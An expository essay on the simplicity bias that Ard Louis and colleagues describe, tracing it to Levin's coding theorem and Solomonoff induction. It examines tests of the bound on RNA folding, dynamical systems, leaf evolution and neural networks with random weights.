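# Ard Louis's simplicity bias and its roots in Levin's coding theorem and Solomonoff induction

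## Random programs and short descriptions: from Solomonoff to Levin, 1960–1974

Ard Louis is a theoretical physicist at the University of Oxford who studies maps from inputs to outputs, such as the map from an RNA sequence to its folded shape, or from the weights of a neural network to the function it computes. He and his co-authors argue that when inputs are chosen at random, an upper bound on the probability of an output x falls exponentially with the complexity of x. Mingard, Rees and colleagues write the bound as P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK̃(x)+b), where K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the complexity of x, and the constants a and b depend on the map and the estimate but not on x. Louis's group calls this pattern simplicity bias. The bound is a weakened form of a theorem published in 1974 by Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Levin's theorem belongs to a theory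 of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, an American, began in 1960. How far one can rely on the bound depends on how much of that theory still holds for the weakened form.

### Shortest programs

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program because it can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine followed by its input. Given a string of bits, it either halts with some output string x or runs forever.

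The theory allows only programs whose end the machine can detect without a blank space or end marker. These are called prefix programs. None can be the beginning of another, since the machine would halt at the end of the shorter one and never read the rest. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, pictures them as intervals on the line from 0 to 1. The program 001 corresponds to all the numbers whose binary digits begin with 001, which fill an eighth of the line, and a program of length l corresponds to an interval of length 2^(-l). The intervals don't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. This result, Kraft's inequality, allows 2^(-l) to serve as a probability.

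The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the string itself.

K(x) depends on the choice of universal machine, but the difference is bounded. Suppose x has a 300-bit program on machine V. Machine U can run the same program if it is preceded by an interpreter for V written for U. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, then x has complexity at most 2,300 on U, and the same interpreter works for every other string. The argument also works in the other direction, which gives the invariance theorem that the two complexities differ by at most a constant c, which depends on the two machines and not on x. In Bédard's example, the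 shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every string.

The theorem gives no value for that number, and people often read more into the theorem than it supports. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two cases. If one fixes two machines first and lets the string grow, the complexities per symbol converge. If one fixes the string first and then chooses the machines, the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large. This is because one can always build a universal machine that prints a chosen string in response to a one-bit program and runs all other programs as usual, with one extra bit added to each.

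A counting argument proves that most strings have no short program on any machine. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n-c) − 1 bit strings shorter than n − c bits that could serve as programs. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, takes c = 7, which means that more than 99% of strings cannot be shortened by more than 7 bits. With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The argument applies to any method of description, including every compression program.

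### Random programs

Solomonoff came to these ideas from the problem of induction, and Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes Kolmogorov complexity as a "side product" of that work. Bayes' rule updates prior probabilities on evidence but does not supply the priors. Solomonoff proposed a source for them in a 1960 technical report for Zator, a small company, and at more length in 1964. One model in Solomonoff (1964), *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigns prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them.

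In modern terms, let a fair coin supply each bit of the program as the machine asks for it. The chance that the coin spells out one particular program p is 2^(-|p|), where |p| is the length of p. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the machine halts with x as its output:

P(x) = sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p that output x.

Without prefix programs, this sum is infinite, as Bédard shows. If a program i prints x and ignores whatever comes after it, then i followed by any string y is also a program for x. There are 2^n strings y of n bits, and each contributes 2^(-|i|) × 2^(-n), so every n adds another 2^(-|i|) to the sum. Prefix programs remove the problem because no extension of a program is itself a program. By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities of all strings then add up to at most 1. The total is strictly less than 1 because some random programs never halt, so mathematicians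 call P a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution.

Solomonoff had not worked all this out in 1964. He wrote in the abstract of his paper that "Few rigorous results are presented", and Sterkenburg credits Levin with the rigorous version, which dates from around 1970.

### Levin's coding theorem

There are now two numbers attached to a string: how briefly one can describe it, and how often a random program prints it. The coding theorem links them:

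2^(-K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x)+O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. The usual reference is Levin (1974), *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*, a short paper mostly about how to define the quantity of information. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also points to independent work by Gregory Chaitin. Levin's dissertation of 1971 had a looser link between complexity and probability, with a logarithmic gap in place of the constant; the English version is Levin's *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010).

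The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for x, which has length K(x), contributes 2^(-K(x)) to the sum, and the other programs can only add to that.

The right-hand inequality is the surprising one, because it implies that whenever many long programs print x, there is also a short one. Bédard imagines a string with three shortest programs and four more that are one bit longer. Together these already make P(x) five times 2^(-K(x)). Levin's result limits how far this multiplier can grow. Longer strings cannot have more and more programs close to the minimum length, and a string with no short program cannot be likely just because a vast number of long programs print it.

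The proof constructs the short program with a procedure that runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and keeps a running total for each output. Whenever a program p halts with output x, the procedure adds 2^(-|p|) to the total for x. Each time the leading 1 in the total's binary expansion appears or moves up a place, the procedure reserves a new codeword for x, whose length in bits is one more than the position of that 1 after the binary point. In Bédard's example, a 5-bit program prints 11011 first, which brings the total to 1/32, and 11011 gets a 6-bit codeword. A 6-bit program then prints the same string and raises the total to 3/64. The leading 1 stays in place, so 11011 gets no new codeword. Later a 3-bit program prints the string and raises the total to 11/64, and 11011 gets a 4-bit codeword.

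By Kraft's inequality, there are enough codewords for every string. The codewords reserved for a given x get shorter as its total grows, so their shares of the line form a geometric series that adds up to no more than P(x), and the sum of P(x) over all x is at most 1. A machine can decode a codeword by repeating the construction until that codeword is reserved, then printing the string it belongs to. On this machine x has a description of about −log2 P(x) + 1 bits. The universal machine can imitate it with a fixed number of extra bits, so K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + O(1), which is the right-hand inequality rearranged. The construction would take an extremely long time, but K(x) depends only on the length of a program, not its running time.

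If the shortest programs for two strings are 80 and 100 bits long, the first string is about 2^20 times, or roughly a million times, more likely than the second, up to the constant. If the constant is 10 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the ratio is between about a thousand and a billion. If it is more than 20 bits, the theorem does not determine which string is more likely.

### Prediction with the universal prior

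Solomonoff induction is prediction by Bayes' rule with algorithmic probability as the prior. After a sequence x, the probability that y comes next is

P(y|x) = P(xy)/P(x),

where xy is x followed by y. For this purpose P(x) has to mean the chance that the output of the machine starts with x, whatever follows, so the theory switches to machines that print their output bit by bit and need not halt. Suppose that x is 01 repeated fifty times. A short program that prints 01 forever contributes to P(x0). A program that keeps up the pattern for exactly a hundred bits and then prints a 1 must also carry the position of the break, which costs extra bits and therefore probability. The prediction leans heavily towards 0.

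For this sequential version, the coding theorem holds only as a slightly weaker inequality. Levin had conjectured that the full theorem would hold, but Péter Gács proved that no constant bounds the gap between probability and shortest description. So a predictor that relies on the single shortest program is close to Solomonoff's but not identical to it.

The method's guarantee comes from another property, dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ, P(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ(x) for every x. That fraction is about 2^(-K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. This follows from the same interpreter argument. Some machine turns coin flips into outputs with exactly the probabilities that μ assigns. The universal machine can imitate it after reading a fixed string r, which the coin produces with probability 2^(-|r|), so P(x) is at least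 2^(-|r|) μ(x).

The prediction guarantee now follows in two lines of algebra. A predictor's log loss on each bit is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A 50–50 forecast has a loss of one bit, a confident and correct forecast has almost none, and a confident mistake has a large one. Since the conditional probabilities multiply, the total loss over a sequence x is −log2 P(x) for Solomonoff's predictor and −log2 μ(x) for its rival. The difference is log2 of μ(x)/P(x), which by dominance is at most K(μ), up to a constant. A rival that can be described in 500 bits can therefore beat Solomonoff's predictor by at most about 500 bits in total, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages 0.0005 bits each.

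This holds on every individual sequence, not just on average. Another predictor can still beat Solomonoff's, but its lead cannot grow without limit. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that outputs only zeros, which beats Solomonoff's predictor on the sequence of all zeros. If the data come from a computable μ, Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem also applies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a version in which the expected squared errors of the predicted probabilities, summed over all time, stay below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, so the errors must shrink to zero.

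No computable predictor can have the same guarantee, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, while the original predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Any predictor that runs on a real computer therefore has to give up part of what makes Solomonoff's prior universal. Philosophers also disagree about whether the prior justifies a preference for simple hypotheses.

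### Three obstacles to practical use

Dingle, Camargo and Louis wanted to apply the coding theorem to problems in biology, physics and finance, and they name three obstacles in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018).

The first is that nobody can compute K(x) in general. If a program could, one could write another program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds some number B. Apart from B, this program has a fixed length, say 1,000 bits, and writing down B takes about 2 log2 B bits more. For B = 2,000, the whole program is about 1,023 bits long. Yet it prints a string that, by assumption, no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. As Shen explains, one can still approach K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and noting each time a shorter one prints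 x. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way of knowing when it has.

The invariance theorem and the coding theorem also hold only up to unknown O(1) terms, which are provably negligible only in the limit of very complex strings. Many systems of scientific interest are far from that limit. Their outputs may be so short that an unknown 20 or 50 bits would exceed any difference in complexity between them.

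The remaining and most basic obstacle is that most maps in science and engineering are not universal machines. They are computable functions that turn every input into an output, so they have no halting problem, and they cannot imitate other machines. Levin's theorem relies on the ability to imitate other machines for both its upper and lower bounds. The lower bound holds because a universal machine accepts the shortest program for x as an input. An RNA molecule cannot take an instruction such as "print 01 fifty times" as input. It folds the sequence it has, and some very simple shapes may form from hardly any sequences.

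## A bound for computable maps, with compression in place of Kolmogorov complexity, 2018–2020

Levin's lower bound fails for maps like RNA folding, but his upper bound still holds in a weaker form. Dingle and colleagues derived this weaker bound in 2018 with a standard argument from Kolmogorov complexity theory. The map need not be universal, because the argument uses a universal machine only to describe the map's outputs.

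### The derivation

A computable map f on n-bit strings has 2^n possible inputs. A program given f and n can list them all, apply f to each, and count how many produce each output x. Dividing that count by 2^n gives P(x), the probability that a randomly chosen input produces x. No computer could finish the list for n = 100, but only the program's length matters here, as in Levin's proof.

The next step gives each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. In a Shannon-Fano-Elias code, each output x occupies a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that is as wide as its probability, P(x). Its codeword is the midpoint of that stretch in binary, cut off after about 1 − log2 P(x) digits. Suppose a map has eight inputs, four of which lead to output A, two to B, and one each to C and D. A occupies the stretch from 0 to 1/2. The midpoint is 1/4, which is 0.01 in binary, so A gets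 the codeword 01. By the same rule, B gets 101, C gets 1101 and D gets 1111.

A short fixed program that has access to f and n can rebuild this whole table and look up a codeword in it. The codeword is therefore a description of x for anyone who already has f and n. The length of the shortest such description is the conditional complexity K(x|f,n), so K(x|f,n) ≤ 1 − log2 P(x) + O(1). Rearranged, this is

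P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x|f,n)+O(1)).

If one in every 1,024 inputs produces a given output, that output has an 11-bit codeword, so its conditional complexity cannot be much more than 11 bits, however irregular it looks. This is a theorem that holds for every computable map.

On its own it is not very useful, since K(x|f,n) depends on the details of the map. A complicated map can have complicated outputs built into it, and those outputs are then easy to describe for anyone who has the map. Dingle and colleagues remove the dependence by considering only simple maps. One way to describe x from scratch is to describe f and n and then add the shortest description of x given both, so

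K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1).

In the other direction, knowing f and n cannot make x harder to describe, so K(x|f,n) ≤ K(x) + O(1). The two complexities therefore differ by at most K(f) + K(n), up to a constant. The rules of RNA folding are the same for sequences of any length, so K(f) stays fixed as sequences get longer. K(n) grows only about as fast as log2 n. For long sequences, both are small compared with the complexity of a typical structure, so K(x) can replace K(x|f,n).

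### From theorem to ansatz

The proof ends here, with an uncomputable quantity in the exponent and an unknown constant next to it. Dingle and colleagues call their last step an "ansatz", a physicist's word for an assumed form that one then tests against data. They replace K(x) with a computable estimate K̃(x), and they let two constants, a and b, absorb the O(1) terms and the quirks of the estimate:

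P(x) ≲ 2^(-aK̃(x)-b).

There is no guarantee that K̃(x) follows K(x), or that a linear function corrects the difference. The argument for using K̃(x) is that compression has worked as a measure of complexity elsewhere, for example in comparing DNA sequences and detecting plagiarism. This section uses the 2018 form of the bound, 2^(-aK̃(x)-b), in which a positive b lowers the bound. Mingard and colleagues write it as 2^(-aK̃(x)+b), so their b has the opposite sign.

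They expect simplicity bias in maps that meet five conditions:

- The map is simple, in the sense that K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for a typical output.
- It has many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities have room to differ.
- It has a large number of outputs, because small systems behave erratically.
- It is nonlinear. Linear maps, they argue, cannot favour any output.
- It is "well behaved", meaning that it doesn't produce a large share of outputs that look random but follow a short rule, as the digits of pi do.

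Estimating a takes only a rough knowledge of the map. If there are N_O possible outputs, their average probability is 1/N_O, and the authors expect the bound to fall to about that value for the most complex output. With b = 0, this means 2^(-a max K̃) ≈ 1/N_O, which gives

a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃(x).

The default guess for b is 0, and a small sample of outputs is usually enough to improve on it.

The bound applies to the probability of each individual output, not to the total probability of all outputs of a given complexity. There are roughly 2^r strings of complexity r, so if each had probability 2^(-r), a random input would be about as likely to give an output of complexity 50 as one of complexity 5.

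### The Lempel-Ziv estimator

In most of the tests, K̃(x) is computed with an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. An earlier occurrence may overlap the new word, so a repeating string needs only one more word once its pattern has appeared. The last word is whatever remains. For a string of n bits, K̃(x) is log2(n) times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. Strings of all zeros or all ones get the value log2(n), because their length is enough to describe them.

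For 16-bit strings log2(n) is 4. The last column below is the bound for a = 0.5 and b = 0.

| String | Words | K̃(x) | Upper bound on P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | constant string | 4 | 1/4 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 12 | 1/64 |
| 0110100110010110 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 0 | 28 | 1/16,384 |

The string in the bottom row is the start of the Thue-Morse sequence, which is built by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of the string so far with its zeros and ones swapped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. The estimator doesn't detect this rule and gives the string about the same score as a string of 16 coin flips. The score is also too high to be a literal number of bits, since writing the string out takes only 16.

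The inflated scale does little harm, because the constant a can correct for it. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) rescales the estimate for small systems so that it runs from 0 to log2(N_O). Missing the rule is a more serious problem, because no choice of a and b can lower the estimate for a simple string without also lowering it for random-looking strings. If half the inputs of some simple map led to the Thue-Morse string, its probability would be 8,192 times the bound in the table, without violating the underlying theorem. The estimator starts to detect the pattern in longer stretches of the sequence, where large blocks recur. Standard compressors find no such blocks in the digits of pi, which is why the bound requires the map to be well behaved.

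### RNA and random matrices

In the 2018 test on RNA, the inputs are sequences of 55 nucleotides and the outputs are secondary structures, which specify which nucleotides bond with each other. There are about 1.3 × 10^33 sequences and about 10^13 structures. Dingle and colleagues generated 20,000 random sequences and folded them with the Vienna package, a standard program that finds the structure with the lowest free energy. They turned each structure into a string of 110 bits, using two bits per nucleotide to record whether it is unpaired, opens a bond or closes one. Most structures are too rare to measure P(x) by counting repeats in a sample, so the team used another program to estimate how many sequences fold into each structure.

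The formula gave a = 0.32, from earlier estimates of the number of structures and the complexity of random strings. At that slope, each extra Lempel-Ziv word lowers the bound about 4.5-fold. They chose b = 3.2 by matching the bound to the most likely structure at the most common complexity. The line runs close to the upper edge of the data. With b = 0 it is about nine times higher, which they still consider reasonable. The slope is more impressive than the height, because they used the measured probabilities to set only the height. They sampled a tiny fraction of the structures, mostly high-probability ones, so the test is more informative about the upper edge than about what lies below it. For sequences of around 10 nucleotides, the pattern is much less clear.

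They found the same pattern in a model of circadian rhythms, a financial trading model and a set of rules for drawing plant-like branching shapes, with slopes between 0.13 and 0.60.

By contrast, in a map that uses a random matrix, the probability of an output does not correlate with its complexity. The map multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, then writes 0 for each negative number in the result and 1 for every other number. It is still strongly biased, as fewer than 0.1% of the outputs account for over half of the inputs.

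The derivation explains the failure. Describing the matrix takes about 1,024 bits, so replacing K(x|f,n) with K(x) could introduce an error of about that size in the exponent. Because the output has only 32 bits, an error that large would mean the bound no longer limits any probability.

To vary the complexity of the map, Louis and his co-authors built 20 × 20 matrices in which each row repeats the one above it, shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. Across 25,000 of these matrices, simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple. Simplicity bias therefore requires a simple map as well as a strong bias. The formula for the slope, a, did badly on the simple matrix map that they plotted, and they had to fit the slope to the data. They also have no general theory of how simple a map must be.

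### A uniform distribution also obeys the bound

The main objection to the bound is that it does not imply bias. Suppose each of N_O outputs comes from the same number of inputs, so that each has probability 1/N_O. The bound is about 1/N_O for the most complex output and higher for the rest, so all of them satisfy it. For example, if all 16-bit strings were equally likely, the string of zeros would have a probability of 1/65,536, far below the table's bound of 1/4.

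In the lecture slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, Louis (2025) concedes this point and adds that if a map is biased, it will be biased in the way the bound describes. The random matrix map shows that this second claim holds only for simple maps, where it follows from the theorem. In a simple map with 2^n outputs, an output that is 2^s times likelier than average has probability 2^(s-n), so its complexity is at most about n − s bits. The theorem therefore restricts which outputs a simple map can favour, but doesn't explain why it favours any.

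In the logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory, simplicity bias depends on how the parameter μ is chosen. The map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1 − x). Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, recorded 25 steps of each trajectory as bits, writing 1 when the number was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When they drew μ at random between 0 and 4, they found clear simplicity bias. Some bias was to be expected, because most values of μ in that range lead to a fixed point or a short cycle. When they held μ at 4, almost every starting point led to chaos and all strings were roughly equally likely, so the bias disappeared. Although the formula is equally simple in both cases, the results differ because the trajectory loses nearly all the information in its random starting point for most values of μ, but not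 at μ = 4.

The match with theory was also looser than it looks in the plots. The predicted slope of log10 P(x) was about −0.30, but a fit to the upper edge of the data gave −0.18. Sampling probably explains part of the gap, since probabilities below one in a million cannot be measured with a million samples. Dingle and colleagues say they have not proved a direct link between these patterns and the coding-theorem argument.

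Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, similarly says of input-output maps in general that researchers observe a bias towards simple outputs, "but we don't understand why". Fink gives an exact theory of one kind of map, a machine built in layers, where each node computes a true-or-false output from everything in the layers beneath it. As the number of layers grows, the distribution becomes exponentially biased towards simple outputs. The theory derives the bias for these machines, which the 2018 argument cannot do.

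### Simple but rare outputs

Without Levin's lower bound, a simple output can be rare. Fifteen zeros followed by fifteen ones, for example, is a very simple string, but a finite state transducer has to count to fifteen to switch at the right moment. Such a machine reads and writes one symbol at a time, and its only memory is a fixed number of internal states. In 2020, Dingle and colleagues used transducers with five states and found that strings of this type had low probability.

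Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found many simple outputs with low probability in nearly every map they considered. They argue that the upper bound is more fundamental than the lower bound, because a simple map that often produced a complex output would in effect be creating information, while a map that rarely produces some simple output breaks no law of information theory.

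The 2020 paper accounts for these outputs through the complexity of their inputs. To describe an input p, one can name its output x and then give the position of p in the list of inputs that lead to x. This list has 2^n × P(x) members, so the position takes at most about n + log2 P(x) bits. Hence K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + n + log2 P(x) + O(1), or

P(x) ≥ 2^(-K(x|f,n) - [n - K(p|f,n)] + O(1)).

The term in square brackets is how many bits simpler p is than a random string. If an output is 20 bits below the upper bound, every input that produces it must be at least about 20 bits simpler than a random one. By the counting argument, only about one string in a million is that simple.

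For most inputs, the bound is close to the true probability of the output they produce. If an output x is at least Δ bits below the bound, then P(x) ≤ 2^(-Δ) × 2^(-K(x|f,n)). By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^(-K(x|f,n)) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of all such outputs is at most 2^(-Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about one random input in a thousand.

Most outputs can still have probabilities far below the bound. In a strongly biased map, most inputs lead to a few outputs, so most of the other outputs have less than the average probability, 1/N_O. The bound never falls much below that average. Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how this affects prediction by guessing which of two outputs was more likely from their complexities alone. For a finite state transducer, they were right for 79% of pairs when random inputs had generated the outputs and 63% when they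 picked the outputs uniformly from a list, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

In 2020 Dingle and colleagues folded all of the roughly one billion RNA sequences of 15 nucleotides, which gave 346 structures. Two of these are symmetric and have the same approximate complexity, 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times likelier than the other. The rarer one has several isolated bonds, which are hard to form, and only specially ordered sequences fold into it. The most complex sequence for the rarer structure scores 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 for the likelier one. This explains the rarity but doesn't help much in predicting it, because finding the most complex input for an output typically requires going through all the inputs, and counting those that produce the output would give its probability directly.

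### Mutations and leaf shapes

Louis and his co-authors have continued to apply simplicity bias to evolution. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version of the bound for mutations. It limits the probability that a small mutation turns one biological shape or pattern, x, into another, y:

P(x→y) ≤ 2^(-aK̃(y|x)-b).

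Here K̃(y|x) estimates the extra information needed to produce y from x. They calculate it as K̃(xy) − K̃(x). They asked whether the probability falls as K̃(y|x) rises, whether the upper edge of the data is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and whether that line has the predicted slope.

In the circadian model, with each starting pattern weighted by the number of its genotypes in the sample, 99% of cases passed the first test and 99% of those passed the second, but the slope was right in only 14% of those that passed both. In a model of self-assembling tiles, only 53% passed even the first test. A random matrix map again showed no simplicity bias overall, but 89% of its cases passed the first test. The theory doesn't explain that success, because the map is not simple. A more likely reason is that changing one input bit often leaves most of the output unchanged, and describing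 a string similar to x takes little extra information. The same effect may explain part of the success in the other models.

Leaves are a more visible example. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* had already cited evidence that mutations are more likely to simplify leaf shapes than to complicate them, and presented this as a prediction of the theory. In November 2026 Louis and James Malone, a graduate student at Oxford, published a study of almost 9,000 digitised plant specimens, which they and their colleagues placed in five evolutionary trees. Indaco reports in *Evolution keeps returning to simple leaf shapes* that in every tree, complex leaves became simple at a rate at least eight times higher than the reverse. The researchers also applied random mutations to a computer model of leaf growth, without selecting for any particular shape,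 and about three-quarters of the resulting leaves were simple and unlobed. In the model, many more combinations of genetic and growth parameters lead to simple leaves than to complex ones. These results are good evidence for a developmental bias towards simple leaves, but comparing just two categories, simple and complex, cannot show whether probability falls exponentially with complexity.

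## The bound applied to neural networks with random weights, 2018–2026

A neural network can also be treated as an input-output map, with its weights as the input and the function it computes as the output. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes the weights until the network answers a set of examples correctly. Modern networks often have many more weights than examples, so they could fit the examples with a vast number of functions, most of which give useless answers to new inputs. Louis and his co-authors argue that training usually doesn't lead to these functions because a simple function takes up a far larger share of the possible weight settings than a complex one.

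### Functions as bit strings

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a small network with seven inputs and one output, all of them 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible input combinations. Writing down the network's output for each one, in binary order, gives a 128-bit string that fully describes the function. With two inputs, the combinations are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the function "exactly one input is 1" becomes 0110. Seven inputs allow 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

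The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. The bound limits P(f) according to the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the string that represents f. The map from weights to functions seems simple enough for the bound to apply, because a short program can describe the layers and the arithmetic, whatever the weights are. The random weights are the input to this map, whereas the random numbers in the random matrix map were part of the map itself.

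The 2018 network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10^8 random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Every function that appeared often had low complexity, as the bound predicts. In a separate test with up to 10^10 settings, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2^128), or roughly 1/(89r). This formula has no adjustable constants, and the result barely depended on which distribution the weights came from. If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample could cover at most ten of these, and the formula is extrapolated to the rest.

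### Weakening the bias

This experiment could not show that simplicity bias makes networks generalise, because the bias in ReLU networks hardly changes with the spread of the weights. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias by using tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, in networks with 10 layers of width 40. They drew the weights from a bell curve and changed its spread, σ_w, from 1 to 8. When σ_w is small, the signals from different inputs become increasingly alike as they pass through the layers. Above about 1, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which even similar inputs produce very different signals. In samples of 10^8 weight settings, simplicity bias weakened as σ_w increased.

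Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was correct, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1. Over 1,000 runs per target, the networks with σ_w = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target, while those with σ_w = 1 most often learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

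Wide initial weights could also harm training for reasons unrelated to the prior. ReLU networks provide a control because their prior barely changes as σ_w increases, and a referee asked how they performed. According to the *Peer Review File*, published with the paper, they still did well at large σ_w when trained with cross-entropy loss, the error measure used in the main experiments. This supports the authors' explanation. With mean squared error, however, ReLU networks got worse as σ_w increased. The initial weights can therefore affect generalisation without changing the prior, and the case for the prior rests mainly on the cross-entropy results.

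### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

The networks with σ_w = 8 were still strongly biased towards simple functions. To explain why they generalised so poorly, Mingard and colleagues look at the prior over complexity, P(K), the probability that a network with random weights computes some function of complexity K. It is the sum of P(f) over all functions with that complexity. There are roughly 2^K of these, so if P(f) falls as 2^(-K), P(K) is nearly flat.

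If P(f) instead falls as 2^(-0.8K), a single function of complexity 20 is 2^80 times more likely than one of complexity 120. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120, so their total probability is 2^20 (about a million) times higher.

In the experiment, P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions at σ_w = 8. The paper estimates that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times likelier than average at σ_w = 8. The average probability is 2^(-128), so even these functions have a probability of around 3 × 10^(-14). That is far too low to observe in 10^8 samples, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. On an ideal complexity scale from 0 to 128 bits, a factor of 10^25 corresponds to a prior that falls roughly as 2^(-0.65K).

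Even a uniform prior obeys the simplicity bias bound, so the bound does not imply a flat P(K). The exact slope is also uncertain because the Lempel-Ziv scale is inflated, and some 128-bit strings score as high as 179. The formula 2^(-K) is an idealised explanation of the measured, nearly flat P(K).

In another test, the authors trained networks on 100 inputs and discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target function's complexity, raising it further had little effect on the error of networks with σ_w = 1, because they rarely found such complex functions. For a learner with no bias, the error grew steadily with the limit.

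### Training compared with random sampling

P(f) describes untrained networks, so the argument also needs training to preserve the bias. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. It is easier to analyse random sampling, which draws weights at random and keeps only those with which the network gets every training example right. By Bayes' rule, each function that fits the training set S then has probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all such functions.

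Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent gives nearly the same result as random sampling. Under that assumption, a theorem from learning theory limits the expected error ε on new inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The more likely a random network is to fit the data, the lower the limit on error. Researchers calculated this limit for networks trained on 10,000 examples to sort images into two groups. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the limit for one network was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so the CIFAR-10 limit is barely informative.

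Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption itself. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, each time from new random weights. They identified each learned function by its answers to 100 test digits, which allows 2^100 possibilities. They also drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a model that matches random sampling exactly for infinitely wide networks. The 913 functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random samples, and each function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% after training and 1.61% with random sampling.

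This is good evidence, but only for the most likely functions, because the rest never appear in the samples. The tasks had to be small, with two classes and 50 to 100 test items, for the same function to turn up more than once. Errors on different images were also nearly independent. The probability of a function is therefore roughly a product of separate error rates for each image, so the match across hundreds of functions may mostly mean that the same images are hard for both methods.

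In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues used random sampling to predict the result of training the seven-input networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, the probability is about one in 850. For each complexity K, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by P(K). The result was close to the distribution of complexities in trained networks for both values of σ_w.

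A referee asked for a statistical test to show that the predicted and actual distributions did not differ significantly. In the tests added in response, their averages differed significantly in all but two cases, but the differences were small compared with the effect of changing σ_w. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, averaged about 0.27 between the prediction and the result and was 2.26 between the two kinds of network.

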